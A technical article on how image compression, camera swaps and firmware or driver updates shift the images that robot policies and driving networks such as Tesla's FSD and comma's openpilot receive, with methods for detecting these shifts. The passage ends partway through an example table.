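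The company comma makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that steers ordinary cars. For *openpilot 0.10*, it trained its driving model on frames that a neural network had compressed and then reconstructed with some loss of detail. This was to prepare for training on images from a new learned simulator, which uses the same compressed representation and so loses the same detail. The company concluded that the loss was negligible and did not make the driving model worse. The release notes give no figures for that comparison, and the final model also included two other training changes, so the effect of compression can't be separated out from its performance on the road.

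Some developers avoid the mismatch by compressing the live images too. The evaluation code in *libero_utils.py*, also copied from OpenVLA, encodes each simulated camera image as a JPEG and decodes it, because the software that built the training dataset did the same. It then shrinks the image with antialiased Lanczos interpolation. PyTorch's *OpenVLAImagePreprocessor* reproduces the sequence, with a default JPEG quality of 95. These steps take little computing time and match the training conditions, even if nobody knows whether the policy depends on them.

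Since version 0.6.0, LeRobot has let users adjust every video encoding setting and has stored the settings with the dataset (Hugging Face, *Tune it your way*, 2026). Merged datasets only have to share a codec and pixel format, so one training set can contain both sharp and heavily compressed recordings. The accompanying benchmark measures file size, speed and pixel error, but not how well a policy trained on the videos performs.

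### How much compression is too much?

Policies often run on a remote server because the robot's own computer isn't powerful enough to run them. If the connection is slow, the robot has to compress its live images much more than a recording program would. An uncompressed colour image uses 24 bits per pixel. JPEG at quality 95, a common default in robot software, reduced this to 1.9 on one real robot's images.

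Kim, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran camera images through codecs before feeding them to policies whose weights stayed fixed. They tested π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6 in simulated kitchens, and π0.5 on two other benchmarks. The conventional codecs were JPEG 2000 and VVC, a recent video standard, and the learned ones included MS-ILLM. They also built their own codec, SPARC, by adding a small network to MS-ILLM that selects which parts of the image get the most bits.

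SPARC generally achieved the best success rates for a given bitrate. In the kitchens, it matched MS-ILLM's success rate with 70% fewer bits for π0, 43% fewer for π0.5 and 24% fewer for GR00T N1.6. The table shows π0.5's success rate in the kitchens at different bitrates.

| Images | Bits per pixel | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 24 | 41% |
| JPEG | 1.08 | 39% |
| SPARC | 0.080 | 61% |
| SPARC | 0.053 | 57% |
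| SPARC | about 0.035 | about 56% |
| SPARC | 0.015 | 14% |

The drop from uncompressed images to JPEG is small enough to be due to chance. SPARC's higher scores do not show that compression helps, because the team trained its decoder to reduce the policy's errors on the demonstrations, so the policy and decoder together had more training than the policy alone. Without tuning the encoder or decoder, success was only 34% at 0.085 bits per pixel.

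SPARC's results are therefore best compared with its own maximum. Each halving of the bitrate lowered them by about 4 percentage points between 0.080 and 0.035 bits per pixel, and by about 33 points below that range.

Lu (2026), in *Kinematic Hypothesis Context*, found a similarly steep drop in success with another policy, OpenVLA-OFT. Lu's codec reduces the data it needs to send by using the robot's known joint movements to predict how the image will change. At 6 kilobits per second, the policy's success rate was 43.1% with this codec and 22.8% with one that used only earlier frames. At 10.7 kilobits per second, the advantage was just 3 percentage points. The policy received two 256×256 images every 0.4 seconds, so these rates correspond to about 0.018 and 0.033 bits per pixel, close to where SPARC's success fell steeply.

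Lu explains the pattern with an approximation. If codec B needs a fraction 1 + γ of codec A's bits for the same image quality, then at a bitrate R the difference in success is

S_B − S_A ≈ −(dS_A / d log R) · log(1 + γ)

The derivative is the slope of the success curve. If we apply it to SPARC's figures, a codec that saved 24% of the bits would gain about 13 points on the steep part of the curve and 2 on the flat part. A comparison on the flat part can therefore miss a real difference between codecs.

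Kim, Ha and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm with three cameras. Each of the three tasks had two stages, such as opening a drawer and then putting a carrot in it. Across four compression levels on two of the tasks, the policy failed the first stage in 2 of 80 attempts with SPARC and 31 of 80 with MS-ILLM. It never failed that stage with uncompressed images. At the strongest compression, across all three tasks, it failed the first stage in 9 of 30 attempts with SPARC and 28 of 30 with MS-ILLM. Eight of the nine SPARC failures were in cup stacking, which requires lining up one rim with another. SPARC stayed competitive down to about 0.15 bits per pixel on this robot, so real images may need more bits than simulated ones.

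Where the detail is lost matters a great deal. In the simulated kitchens, covering the 30% of the uncompressed image that SPARC gave the most bits, such as the gripper and the target object, cut success from 41% to 2%. Covering a random 30% cut it only to about 35%.

These experiments test stronger compression than ordinary recording, which produces only mild artefacts. Performance drops sharply at about 0.035 bits per pixel, roughly a fiftieth of the bitrate of quality-95 JPEG. Such strong compression is also worthwhile only on slow connections. SPARC took about 125 milliseconds to encode and decode an image in the tested set-up, so JPEG delivered images sooner on connections faster than about 1 megabit per second.

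### Tasks that depend on fine detail

Mild compression could still matter for tasks that depend on small visual differences. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) tested nine vision-language models on images at four JPEG settings (the default and qualities of 70, 80 and 90). People can hardly tell the resulting images apart. The models' ranking changed considerably with JPEG quality on BLINK's relative-depth test, where a model must say which of two marked points in a picture is closer to the camera. On MME, a more conventional benchmark, only one pair of models swapped places.

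Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the finer visual detail that depth judgements require. If they are right, the effect would be a concern for robots, which need to judge depth to grasp things. But small changes in score can reorder models that are close together, and five of the nine models were within 2.4 percentage points of each other, or about two questions, with the benchmark's usual markers. The result is therefore a stronger reason to keep JPEG quality constant in comparisons than to expect a robot to fail.

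Depth cameras need more care, because each pixel value is a distance. If software stores a range of 0.3 to 8 metres in the 256 levels of an ordinary image, each step is 3 cm, which is more than the thickness of many objects a robot has to grasp. LeRobot's video format for depth uses 4,096 levels, which reduces the step to about 2 mm if the levels are evenly spaced. Hugging Face warns that lossy compression can still corrupt the distances in ways that people would not notice in a picture. LeRobot can also store depth images without loss.

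## What happens when a camera is replaced with a different model?

Teams replace a camera when it breaks, when its maker discontinues it or when a better one comes out. Even if the new camera sits in the same mount and the software resizes and compresses its images as before, the images change in appearance (colour, noise, sharpness and contrast) and geometry (where objects appear and how large they look). The geometry depends on the camera's focal length, image centre and lens distortion, which are called its intrinsics.

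The evidence is more direct for changes in geometry than for changes in appearance. Researchers have measured the effects of appearance mostly on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. In a test of geometry on a robot arm, one new lens halved a policy's score and another cut it almost to zero.

### Why copied settings give different colours

Copying the old camera's settings to the new one doesn't reproduce the old camera's images. In the earlier white-balance example, the ISP divided red by 1.2 and blue by 0.5 to make a grey card look grey. Suppose the new sensor's filters pass less red and more blue, so that the same card under the same lamp gives red, green and blue values of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.30. The old divisors turn these into 0.42, 0.50 and 0.60, or about (171, 186, 202) after a gamma of 2.2, which is a visible blue tint. A white-balance setting in kelvin should transfer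 better, because each camera uses its own calibration to convert the temperature into multipliers.

If the new lens lets through half as much light, the same exposure time and gain also produce a darker image, in which a grey value of 118 becomes 86. Doubling the exposure time restores the brightness but doubles the motion blur.

The manufacturer's processing is harder to match than the sensor. For *Uni-ISP*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) photographed about 500 scenes with five synchronised phones from Apple, Google, Huawei, Samsung and Xiaomi. They trained a neural network to turn each phone's raw data into the picture that the phone had produced. The network's inputs included which phone to imitate and the exposure time, ISO and aperture of each shot. It reached 29.2 decibels, which by the earlier formula corresponds to a typical error of about 9 levels out of 255. The best earlier method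 reached 26.7 decibels, or about 12 levels. Someone trying to make a new robot camera imitate an old one usually has much less information.

### A simulated sensor swap

Hansen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when only the sensor changes. They used an approximate reverse ISP to give ordinary photographs the colour response, black level and noise of a particular sensor. They trained MobileNet, a small classifier, on simulated images from ON Semiconductor's AR0231 sensor and tested it on simulated images from Sony's IMX290.

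With an ISP tuned to each sensor, accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. Without an ISP, it fell by 22.2 points, from 53.9% to 31.7%, according to the paper's table, though the drop is given as 21.8 points in the text. The tuned ISP helps because its black level, white balance and colour matrix suit each sensor.

The loss of 4.3 points probably understates the effect of swapping real cameras. Both simulated sensors used the same ISP algorithms, whereas cameras from two manufacturers usually also differ in tone mapping, sharpening and denoising. Tone mapping may matter most. In experiments by Hansen and colleagues, it added 5.8 points to classifiers' accuracy on average, while denoising added less than 0.3. Those classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of image, however, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of a mismatch.

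Real photographs were also much harder to classify than simulated ones. The team took 4,000 pictures of 50 objects with an IMX290, and the largest MobileNet trained on simulated images from that sensor classified only 15% of the pictures correctly. The team attributes the low accuracy to worse lighting and more noise.

### Five phones and one classifier

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020), Cidon, Pergament and colleagues fixed five phones in front of a computer screen in a closed room with light-blocking curtains. The screen showed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and each phone photographed them from five angles. The same MobileNetV2 classifier then processed every photograph.

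Average accuracy differed little between phones, ranging from 59% to 64%. But the classifier often gave different answers for the same picture, depending on the phone. To measure this, the team defined instability as the share of pictures that the classifier gets right with at least one camera and clearly wrong with at least one other. If cᵢⱼ is 1 when the classifier is right about picture i on camera j, and 0 when it is wrong, then

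instability = share of pictures i for which maxⱼ cᵢⱼ = 1 and minⱼ cᵢⱼ = 0

A picture that the classifier gets wrong on every phone doesn't count as unstable, even if the wrong answers differ. Across the five phones, instability was 14% to 17%.

To find the causes, the team took raw images from an iPhone and a Samsung, the only two of the phones that could save them, and varied the processing one step at a time. To test the effect of processors and operating systems, they ran the classifier on five other phones, using identical image files.

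| What differed | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| Five phones | 59–64% | 14–17% |
| Two raw converters | 50.0% and 54.8% | 14.1% |
| Four file formats | 53.9–55.2% | 9.7% |
| Three JPEG qualities | 54.0–54.5% | 7.6% |
| Processor and operating system | – | 0.6% |

The two raw converters, Adobe Photoshop and ImageMagick, stood in for two different ISPs. Both started from the same raw images, but for one picture in seven the classifier was right on only one of the two versions. Overall accuracy was 4.8 points higher with ImageMagick, so the classifier must have been right only on ImageMagick's version for about 9% of pictures and only on Photoshop's for about 5%. These differences partly cancel out in the average, so the accuracy gap is much smaller than the share of pictures affected.

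The rows of the table don't add up to a total. Instability rises with the number of cameras or programs in the comparison, since a single different result makes a picture count as unstable. The small effect in the last row apparently came from differences in how the phones decoded JPEG files, and it disappeared when the team used PNG files.

Saving raw images and converting them all with the same program lowered the instability between the iPhone and the Samsung by only about 11.5% of its original value. The rest could come from sensors, lenses, processing that the phones apply before saving a "raw" image, and random noise. Noise alone can change the classifier's answer. The Samsung took two photographs of a bottle within seconds, without anyone touching it, and the classifier labeled one a water bottle and the other a bubble. The classifier had low confidence on most unstable pictures, so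 a tiny difference in the image could change the label.

None of these experiments involved a robot. A policy outputs movements several times a second, so it may correct a small error when the next image arrives. But a new camera changes every image in a similar way, so the errors could keep pushing the arm in the same direction.

Cidon and colleagues' distinction between accuracy and instability is still useful for robots. A policy could keep the same success rate after a camera change but fail at different object positions than before. To detect this change, a team would also need repeated rollouts with the old camera, because the outcome at a given position can vary by chance, as it did in Cowling's repeated test.

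### What a new focal length does

An object of width S at distance Z from the camera spans

w = f·S / Z

pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. A 5 cm cube at 50 cm spans 60 pixels if f is 600, and 50 pixels if f is 500. The first camera would show a 50-pixel cube if the cube were 60 cm away. A policy that learned to judge distance by size with the first camera would therefore place the cube 10 cm too far away when it runs on the second.

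With a wrist camera, the distance error gets smaller as the gripper approaches, but there is also less room for error. Suppose the policy learned to close the gripper when the cube is 10 cm from the camera and spans 300 pixels. With the new camera, the cube spans 300 pixels at 8.3 cm, so the gripper would go 1.7 cm too deep and might hit the table.

With a fixed camera above a table, the error is mostly sideways. An object 20 cm to the right of the centre line, at a distance of 50 cm, appears 240 pixels from the image centre with the old camera and 200 with the new one. In training, 200 pixels corresponded to 16.7 cm, so the arm would reach 3.3 cm short. An object at the image centre would be unaffected. A shifted image centre moves everything by the same amount, and a 10-pixel shift would cause an error of nearly 1 cm at this distance.

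If the gripper is visible, the image still contains enough information to get the distance right. Suppose the fingertips have width G and are a distance d from the camera. The ratio of the cube's apparent width to theirs is

(f·S/Z) / (f·G/d) = S·d / (G·Z)

The focal length cancels out when a policy compares the cube's size in pixels with the gripper's, so a policy that relied on this comparison would work with the new camera. But if all the demonstrations come from one camera, the cube's absolute size in pixels works just as well during training, and the network doesn't have to learn the comparison.

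A different angle of view changes how large objects look to the policy, but higher resolution alone does not, because software resizes the images anyway. Shrinking a 640-pixel-wide image with a focal length of 600 pixels to a width of 224 pixels reduces the focal length to 210 pixels. A 1,280-pixel-wide image with a focal length of 1,200 pixels also ends up at 210.

Lens distortion can create a mismatch that resizing the whole picture cannot correct, as when a fisheye lens replaces an ordinary one. With an ordinary lens of focal length f, an object at an angle θ from the camera's axis appears at a distance of f·tan θ from the image centre. With a common type of fisheye lens, the distance is f·θ, with θ in radians. Near the centre these distances are almost equal, but at 60 degrees they are 1.73f and 1.05f.

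### New lenses on a robot's wrist

Xue, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Camera Choice*, tested whether policies trained with one wrist-mounted fisheye camera work with another. In simulation, they trained Diffusion Policy on six tasks with one lens setting and tested it with five other lens settings. Success fell sharply with some of the new settings.

The paper is inconsistent about which settings were worst. Its main text gives settings 3 and 4 as examples, but its supplement gives 4 and 5. This matters because setting 3 has the same focal length and distortion as the training setting and differs only in its scale factor, which is 1.0 instead of 0.9. If success did collapse in setting 3, a small change in scale was enough to cause it.

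The team then tested scale on a real arm picking up and placing an object. They kept the training camera and changed only the size of objects in its images. Cropping an image to 70% of its width and height and enlarging it back to full size makes objects 1.43 times as large. To make objects smaller, the team shrank the image and filled the border with black. The table gives scores from 0 to 1, averaged over 20 trials, with partial credit for incomplete success.

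| Object size compared with training | Diffusion Policy | With random scaling | π0.5 | With random scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 | 0.000 | 0.725 | 0.375 | 0.900 |
| 1.18 | 0.350 | 0.950 | 0.875 | 1.000 |
| 1.00 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.87 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.975 |
| 0.77 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.150 | 1.000 |

The robot erred in the direction expected from the cube example. When objects looked larger than in training, the robot tried to grasp them from too high up. When they looked smaller, it reached too deep and often collided with the object.

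For the random scaling columns, the team resized each training image by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. An object's absolute size in the image was then no longer a reliable guide to its distance, so the policy had to use other cues, such as the object's size relative to the gripper. Random scaling raised the score at every changed size except one, where Diffusion Policy stayed at 0.75, and it didn't lower the score at the original size. All the test factors were within the range used in training, so the results don't show how the policies would handle larger changes.

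The strongest crop also removes half of the picture, which could have caused some of the failures. But the missing half can't fully explain Diffusion Policy's score of zero, because the version trained with random scaling scored 0.725 on equally cropped images.

Finally, the team changed the lens. A π0.5 policy trained with a 180-degree lens scored 1.00 with that lens and 0.50 with a 150-degree lens, which makes objects look about 1.2 times as large. With a 220-degree lens, which makes them look about 0.8 times as large, it scored close to zero. The paper prints this score as 0.0025, but 20 trials scored in half points cannot produce that number, so it may be a misprint for 0.025. Random scaling raised the score to 0.95 with the 150-degree lens and 0.60 with the 220-degree lens.

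The real lenses lowered scores more than the change in object size alone would suggest. The ordinary π0.5 policy scored 0.875 when cropping enlarged objects 1.18 times, but 0.50 with the 150-degree lens. The policy trained with random scaling scored 1.00 when software shrank objects to 0.77 of their size, but 0.60 with the 220-degree lens. Some of this may be chance, since each setting had only 20 trials. Distortion is another likely cause, because random scaling resizes the whole image evenly and doesn't reproduce the distortion of a different lens. Colour and sharpness may have differed too.

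Small changes in scale seem much less harmful. The missing crop in OpenVLA's preprocessing, described in the previous section, changed object size by about 5% and lowered success by about 3 percentage points.

The study's policies may have been unusually sensitive to the lens because they used only a wrist camera, without a fixed camera or readings of the arm's position. Position readings would give the gripper's height, which could limit depth errors when the table height never changes. Many deployed policies receive these readings, but a policy may still rely more on a misleading image than on them.

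A replacement camera that makes an existing policy fail can still be better for training a new one. Xue and colleagues also trained separate policies for a 180-degree fisheye camera and an ordinary 60-degree camera. In a scene with a richly patterned background, the fisheye policies averaged 0.67 across three real-world tasks, while the ordinary-camera policies averaged 0.37. When position readings were added, the averages were 0.87 and 0.52. The fisheye camera captures more of the surroundings, which helps the policy locate the gripper.

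### Tesla's change of cameras

Tesla has changed cameras across a large fleet. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, controls the car using camera images. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026), Tesla installed the older equipment, Hardware 3, from early 2019 to early 2023. Its successor is Hardware 4, also called AI4.

The front cameras' resolution rose from 1280×960 (1.2 megapixels) to 2896×1876 (5.4 megapixels), according to Not Tesla App's *How to Check If Your Tesla Has Hardware 3 (HW3)*. The rear camera changed much less, from 1280×960 to 1448×938. Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* reports that Tesla also replaced three front cameras with two, using digital zoom instead of a telephoto lens.

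Electrek also lists a new colour filter, with red, green and blue pixels instead of only red and clear ones. That would greatly change how the images look, but some entries in the comparison are estimates and this one is questionable. A camera with only red and clear pixels can't distinguish green from blue, yet owners have published colour footage from the old cameras.

A network trained on the old images can't use the new ones without some conversion. Shrinking a 2896×1876 image to a width of 1,280 pixels gives a height of 829, not 960, so software has to crop, stretch or pad it. If the new lens has a different angle of view, the software must correct for that too.

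Tesla has said little publicly about how it handled this, and most of what it has said comes from its chief executive, Elon Musk. According to a paraphrase by Torque News, Musk said in August 2023 that version 12 of the software would need retraining from scratch for Hardware 4 because the cameras differ. Version 12 uses a neural network trained on driving video to make decisions previously made by hand-written code. Musk also wrote that software for Hardware 4 cars would lag by at least six months. Version 11, which still used the hand-written code, reached those cars within two days of that post.

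When version 12 came out, Tesla had not yet retrained it for the new cameras. In March 2024, Musk said, "All training is for Hardware 3, with HW4 running in emulation mode" (quoted in Zlatev, 2024, *Tesla emulates FSD 12 on Hardware 4.0 vehicles*). He did not explain in that remark what emulation did to the images. According to Singh's *What’s Coming in Tesla FSD V13*, the software reduced the new cameras' images to the resolution of the old ones. This is plausible, but Singh does not attribute it to Tesla.

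Version 13 used the new images directly. Its release notes, reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla starts FSD v13 rollout to early access non-employees (Release Notes)*, list full-resolution AI4 video at 36 frames per second and "native AI4 inputs". The wide release began in December 2024 (Electrek, 2024), about 16 months after Hardware 4 cars first received Full Self-Driving.

For months, Tesla ran a network trained on images from the old cameras in cars with the new ones, on public roads. This shows that a network can be moved to new cameras with some form of conversion, but not how much performance is lost. Tesla does not appear to have published a comparison of the same network on both sets of cameras. Version 13 was also trained on 4.2 times as much data, so its improvement over version 12 cannot be attributed to native images alone.

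In *Tesla's HW3 and HW4 Cameras*, Armstrong discusses footage that an owner called DirtyTesla recorded with both the HW3 and HW4 cameras at the same location and in the same light. The HW4 images were sharp enough to read licence plates and had different colours and exposure. The new rear camera also had a much wider view, with a strong fisheye effect, but only 13% more pixels across, so objects behind the car may well cover fewer pixels than before. The recorded footage may differ from what the network receives, and it doesn't show how well the car drives.

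The cameras also complicate upgrades of older cars. In April 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 could not support unsupervised driving, mainly because its computer has only an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth. Upgrading a car to Hardware 4 would require replacing its cameras as well as its computer, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026). This may be because the network now depends on the new cameras' images, but the two generations also appear to use different data connections, which alone could explain the need for new cameras.

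## What do firmware, driver and software updates change, and how can a team notice?

An update to firmware, a driver or a vendor library can change a robot's images even if nobody touches the camera, and such updates are frequent. RealSense (2026) lists about 40 firmware versions for its D400 cameras between February 2018 and March 2026, or one every two to three months.

No published experiment appears to have run the same robot policy before and after a firmware, driver or software update. Any claim that these updates harm policies is therefore inferred from how image pipelines work and from tests of related changes, such as new lenses, other phones and different resizing programs. The evidence that updates change the images themselves is much stronger.

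### openpilot and Tesla

comma's driving devices used to turn raw images into colour ones on the graphics processor (GPU). With openpilot 0.9.8, in 2025, comma moved this work to the device's ISP. The new pipeline keeps the same processing steps, uses 500 milliwatts less power and leaves the GPU free to run neural networks. comma describes the new images as indistinguishable from the old ones, but gives no pixel measurements and no comparison of the driving model on both.

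The description is plausible, since comma controlled both versions and could copy each step. But the update also cut the delay between camera and control by 10 ms, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 30 cm. A shorter delay should generally help, though it still differs from earlier conditions.

The same release changed how comma tests its models. An older test failed whenever a model's outputs changed unexpectedly. comma replaced it with comparison plots for a developer to inspect and a simulated drive around a fixed track. The simulator renders its own pictures, so the drive presumably can't reveal a fault in the real camera's ISP. Qodo's *Testing Camera Exposure Control Implementation in OpenPilot* describes another automated test, which converts frames from all three cameras to grey and checks their mean and median pixel values. That should catch a badly exposed picture, but it would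 miss many colour errors.

openpilot 0.11.1, from 2026, deliberately changed the pictures from the camera that watches the driver. comma turned on the kind of tone mapping that the road cameras already had. It also stopped combining neighbouring pixels on the sensor and now shrinks the picture after demosaicing, which preserves more detail at the same final size.

That release also included a new model for detecting phone use. comma tested it on 1,000 hand-labelled pictures of drivers and on 80 difficult ones with an unused phone mounted on the dashboard, but does not report results separately for the old and new images. comma also ran one model on recordings from 71 devices and found less phone use after the new model was introduced. If the new images arrived in the same period, part of that drop could be due to the model missing more phones in them.

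Tesla owners noticed a change in camera image quality after a software update. Kothari (2023), in *FSD Beta Testers Notice Improved Camera Quality In Latest Tesla Upgrade*, describes clips that owners recorded with versions 11.4.6 and 11.4.7 of Full Self-Driving on the same side cameras. One owner found the older footage oversaturated and the newer footage sharper, with more natural colours. At night the new picture was better but slightly grainy. The clips don't show whether the change also affected the driving network's input or only the video that owners can view, and they don't test how well the cars drove.

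### Changes in vendors' release notes

The table gives examples from RealSense, Stereolabs (2026), Stereolabs' *GMSL2 Drivers for ZED X Cameras* and Luxonis' *Release Notes* (2026). Luxonis makes robot cameras and the software that controls them, DepthAI. JetPack is NVIDIA's system software for the small computers on many robots.

| Update | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| RealSense firmware 5.12.15.50 | October 2021 | Turns on auto-exposure priority for colour by default |
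| ZED X driver 1.2.2 | January 2025 | Turns off a denoiser on JetPack 6.1 and 6.2 |
| ZED X driver 1.3.0 | March 2025 | Repairs that denoiser |
| ZED X driver 1.4.1 | March 2026 | Stops the system from reverting to a faulty ISP library that blurred images |
| ZED SDK 5.5 | September 2026 | Corrects manual white balance, which had worked backwards |
| DepthAI 3.12.0 | November 2026 | Crops, stretches or pads images as each network's file specifies |
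| DepthAI 3.12.1 | November 2026 | Stops using the colour driver for certain monochrome sensors |

Most of these updates fixed faults, but a policy trained on the faulty images has adapted to them, so the fix causes a distribution shift.

The white-balance correction in ZED SDK 5.5 affects only teams that had locked their white balance. In earlier versions, setting a higher colour temperature made the picture cooler instead of warmer, and the blue channel went black at the warm end of the range. A team could still have found a value that looked right by trial and error, but the same script with that value produces different colours after the update. Automatic white balance already worked correctly, so teams that used it would see no change.

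The RealSense change mostly affects scripts that don't set auto-exposure priority, because they would get the new default. This setting normally lets a camera reduce its frame rate to allow a longer exposure in dim light. A script that explicitly turned it off would work as before, but a camera using the new default could slow from 30 frames per second to 15 at dusk and produce more motion blur.

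The DepthAI change can move objects in the image. Older versions cropped the picture even when the network's file asked for stretching. The update stretches it when the file asks for that, and still crops it when the file specifies nothing. In the earlier example with a 640×480 camera and a 224×224 input, updating would move the mug from 187 pixels to 168. This is an improvement if the network learned from stretched images, but a fault if somebody had retrained it on cropped ones without changing the file.

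Some users report changes that no release note mentions. In *gain performance get worse on color image after firmware update to 5.12.12*, Li reports using a RealSense D415 in a 3D scanner since 2018. After an update from firmware 5.9.2, the colour images had higher gain and much more noise by default, and lowering the gain setting to 1 didn't restore smooth gradations. RealSense support suspected that the computer had an incompatible software version. Li tried the recommended minimum version, which didn't help, and asked how to return to firmware 5.10.6. The discussion ended without a confirmed cause.

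Teams cannot always return to older firmware. RealSense does not allow new D455 cameras to run firmware 5.12.15.50 or earlier, so a team that replaces a broken D455 with a new one may be unable to install the firmware used to record the demonstrations.

High-dynamic-range (HDR) modes, which combine several exposures into one picture, have also changed in several products. Basler's *Stereo visard Software Image 25.04.0* made the exposures more even. The ZED X driver 1.4.1 reduced noise in the ZED X One 4K's HDR mode. In *ZED X One 4k bad quality when HDR is enabled*, enunes reported that pictures from this model were even darker after an update, and Stereolabs staff thought the ISP's tuning was probably at fault.

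Updates can alter geometry as well. Firmware 5.11.6.200 corrupted the calibration table of the RealSense D435i, and the company withdrew the firmware. Before an October 2026 patch, the ZED SDK silently used the calibration files in its default folder if the user's folder path lacked a final slash. The patched SDK uses the files the user intended, which could slightly shift objects in images corrected for lens distortion.

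### When the same camera comes back different

Some changes follow a restart or a loose cable. The cases below come from support forums, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

*Lerobot Camera Backend Issues* describes someone who recorded demonstrations with an SO-101 arm and two webcams, trained a policy overnight, and found the next morning that LeRobot could no longer use the cameras, although other programs still could at 640×480. LeRobot had tried to switch the cameras to JPEG frames. When that failed, it only printed a warning and continued with the default format. A later check then stopped it, reporting a failure to set the width to 640 pixels even though the width was already 640.

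Without that second check, the policy might have run on a different image format from the one in its training data, and only a line of text would have indicated the change. The webcam also offered uncompressed frames at the same size and rate, so the pictures would have looked normal. The user got the cameras working by making OpenCV use Linux's standard camera interface. Another user with the same error had three OpenCV packages of different versions installed, and the error disappeared once all three had the same version.

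In *How to use the `lerobot_eval` command*, a camera switched from 640×480 to 1280×800 and would not switch back. Someone replied that they suspected the same OpenCV problem, though nobody confirmed it. They added that a camera's identifier can change when the computer restarts or someone reconnects the cable. On a robot with two similar webcams, this could swap the front and wrist views that the policy receives.

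*D455 Auto-Exposure Gradually Overexposes (White-Out) After Startup on ROS1 Noetic* describes a camera whose colour image started normally and turned completely white within seconds. Restarting the camera's software helped only until the next power cycle. The post lists firmware 5.13.0.55, but the attached settings file lists 5.14.0.0. The file may have come from another camera, but the mismatch makes it harder to tell which combination of firmware and software produced the fault.

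A ZED X had the opposite problem and stopped adapting to changes in light. In *ZedX not auto adjusting?*, benijohn drove a vehicle from indoors to outdoors and got blown-out pictures, then very dark ones on the way back. A command that reads the configuration confirmed that automatic exposure and white balance were on, but it shows only what the software has requested, which may differ from what the camera is doing. The same cameras adjusted normally under ROS 2, the newer version of a common robot software framework. Stereolabs no longer maintains its software for the older version, so nobody found the cause.

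Reconnection can also discard locked settings. According to ROS's *Class CameraControl*, Luxonis cameras start with continuous autofocus, automatic white balance, automatic exposure and flicker protection for 50 Hz mains. Since version 3.11.0, DepthAI has automatically reconnected a camera that drops out of a group. A program that sends its fixed settings only at startup should check that they survive a reconnection. If they don't, a robot's camera in North America would return in automatic mode with the wrong flicker setting.

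### Recording versions and reading settings back

The easiest precaution is to save a list of software versions with every dataset and set of rollouts. The list should include the camera's serial number and the versions of its firmware, the driver, the operating system, the vendor's library, OpenCV and the policy code. A program can collect most of this when recording starts.

Some changes depend on the versions of two components, so a team needs to check both. DepthAI 3.12.1 selects the right driver for the monochrome sensors only with version 1.48.0 or later of the camera's operating system. The upper limit for automatic exposure that Luxonis added in DepthAI 3.1.0 needs operating system 1.19.1. Two robots with the same DepthAI version can therefore produce different images if their cameras run different operating system versions.

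The list should include tuning files too. Luxonis' *Image Quality* offers a replacement file for dim rooms that raises the longest automatic exposure from 33 to 200 ms. Software can save a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file.

The next step is to read the settings from the camera after each connection and compare them with the saved ones. This would have helped Cowling, whose cameras had changed a setting without anyone noticing. The values should come from the camera itself because, as in benijohn's case, a configuration file can be correct while the camera works incorrectly.

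A camera can misreport a setting or fail to apply a new one. Before ZED SDK 5.5, some settings on ZED X cameras read back one too low, so an exposure compensation of 10 came back as 9. A script that saved this value every evening and restored it every morning could have lowered the setting by one each day. RealSense lists an open fault in which the infrared laser's power stays at 150 when a user sets it to 360 while the camera is running.

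Logged values can also belong to the wrong frame. Until the October 2026 patch, software that read exposure and gain from a ZED recording got the values of a later frame. The offset was one or two frames in ordinary compressed recordings and about six in lossless ones, and older recordings still have it. An exposure loop that closes a fifth of the gap per frame completes about three-quarters of its adjustment in six frames, so using the logged exposure to correct a frame during that adjustment could make it worse.

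Updates can alter processing steps that have no user setting, so the images can change even when every setting reads back correctly. To detect such a change, a team has to examine the images.

### Photographing a colour chart

A printed chart with grey and coloured patches gives the camera the same target each time. The team fixes it in place, moves the arm out of view, and takes about 20 photographs under the usual lamps. If the update is planned, it is best to photograph the chart just before and after it, so the lamps have little time to change. After an unplanned update, a second camera that didn't receive it can show whether the light changed.

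The pattern of differences often points to the step responsible:

| Difference on the chart | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| All greys brighter or darker by the same factor | Exposure time or gain |
| Greys have a tint | White balance |
| Dark and light greys change by different factors | Tone curve or black level |
| Greys match but colours differ | Colour matrix or saturation |
| Edges have stronger or weaker rims | Sharpening |
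| Pixels vary more or less between photographs | Gain or denoising |
| Corners of the chart have moved | Cropping, resizing, calibration or a bumped camera |

Comparing greys works best after undoing the gamma curve, as far as the team knows it. With automatic exposure, everything else in view also has to be the same as before. It then helps to test separately whether the camera still adapts, for example by dimming the lamps for a few seconds, which would have revealed the fault in benijohn's cameras.

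### Comparing new images with the training images

A test chart helps only if someone photographed it when recording the demonstrations. Otherwise the team has to use the training images as the reference. The best ones are the earliest frames of each demonstration after exposure has settled, because the arm is usually still in its starting position.

Four simple measurements cover most changes. Brightness is the average grey value. The colour ratios R/G and B/G, taken from a grey surface, show a tint. Saturation is (max − min)/max, where max and min are the largest and smallest of a pixel's three colour values. For sharpness, software computes

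D = left + right + above + below − 4 · centre

at every pixel and takes the variance of D over the image. Blurring lowers this number, while both sharpening and noise raise it.

Suppose a team has the first frames of 50 demonstrations with a grey card in view, and takes 10 new ones after a firmware update. Without anyone's knowledge, the update has lowered the red multiplier in white balance by 8%. With a gamma of 2.2, the card's red value falls from 118 to 113.6 and the other two channels stay at 118. If s is the spread (standard deviation) of a measurement between frames, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

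s · √(1/50 + 1/10) ≈ 0.35 s

The spreads below are invented but plausible for a card under steady lamps.

| Measurement on the card | Training average | Spread | New average | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 118.0 | 2.0 | 116.7 | −1.9 |
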